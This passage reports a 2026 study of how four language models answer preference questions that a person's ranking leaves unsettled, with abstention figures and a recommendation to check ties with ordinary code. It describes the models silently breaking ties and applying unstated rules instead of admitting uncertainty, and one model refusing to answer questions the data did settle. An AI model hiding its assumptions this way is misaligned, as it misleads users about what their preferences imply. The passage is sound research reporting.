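If a program of this kind uses a language model to work out what a person's recorded preferences imply, the model may break a tie without telling anyone. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b questions about people's preferences, 30 of each type. The preferences settled the answers to only some of the questions. On the rest, the researchers counted an answer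 as correct only if the model said it couldn't tell.

For example, suppose someone has ranked 50 items, and a model is asked whether she would rather have her 1st and 10th choices together or her 2nd and 3rd. Her ranking doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show how much more she values one item than another. The models almost never abstained on questions like this.

| Model | Abstained, complete ranking | Abstained, incomplete ranking | Abstained, ranking with ties |
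|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 80–100% of their answers, the models chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item. They did so even when the choice was between that item alone and a bundle of 20 others. Hosseini and colleagues sorted the answers about bundles that the ranking alone couldn't order, and found that each model applied this rule without stating it in at least 70% of them, while none stated it as an assumption in more than 17%.

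A model that treated Nadia's priorities the same way would use only the one she ranks first. If that were pay, the model would choose the freight job if it paid one dollar more, regardless of how the job affected her holidays.

The models used other hidden rules too:

- **Breaking ties.** The researchers asked whether an item was among a person's top choices when it was tied for the last place. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time, Claude 40%, gpt-oss-120b 30% and Gemini never. Otherwise the models nearly always said yes. Asked only to list the top choices, Gemini always broke the tie to return the exact number, while GPT-5.2 did so 40% of the time.
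- **Filling gaps.** Gemini sometimes added missing items to the end of a ranking in alphabetical order.
- **Counting wins.** When a list of pairwise preferences didn't connect two items, Claude and Gemini sometimes compared how many other items each one beat, or assumed that the user had made a typing error.

When they could answer "not enough information", all four models correctly did so for the unconnected pairs almost every time. But Claude also chose this answer when the list did settle the question, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33%. Letting the models write code removed their errors on long rankings, but they wrote their hidden rules into the programs, and their answers about unsettled bundles were always wrong.

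These results come from randomly generated preferences, and newer models may do better. With only 30 questions of each type, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The unsettled questions lack information, so they don't show how the models would treat options on a par. A real person would probably know which bundle she wanted, and the program could ask her.

Checking for ties with ordinary code is safer than relying on the language model. The code can compare the two options on every utility in the learned set and return one of four results: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or the utilities rank them differently. The language model can then explain the result to Nadia and pass on her answer.
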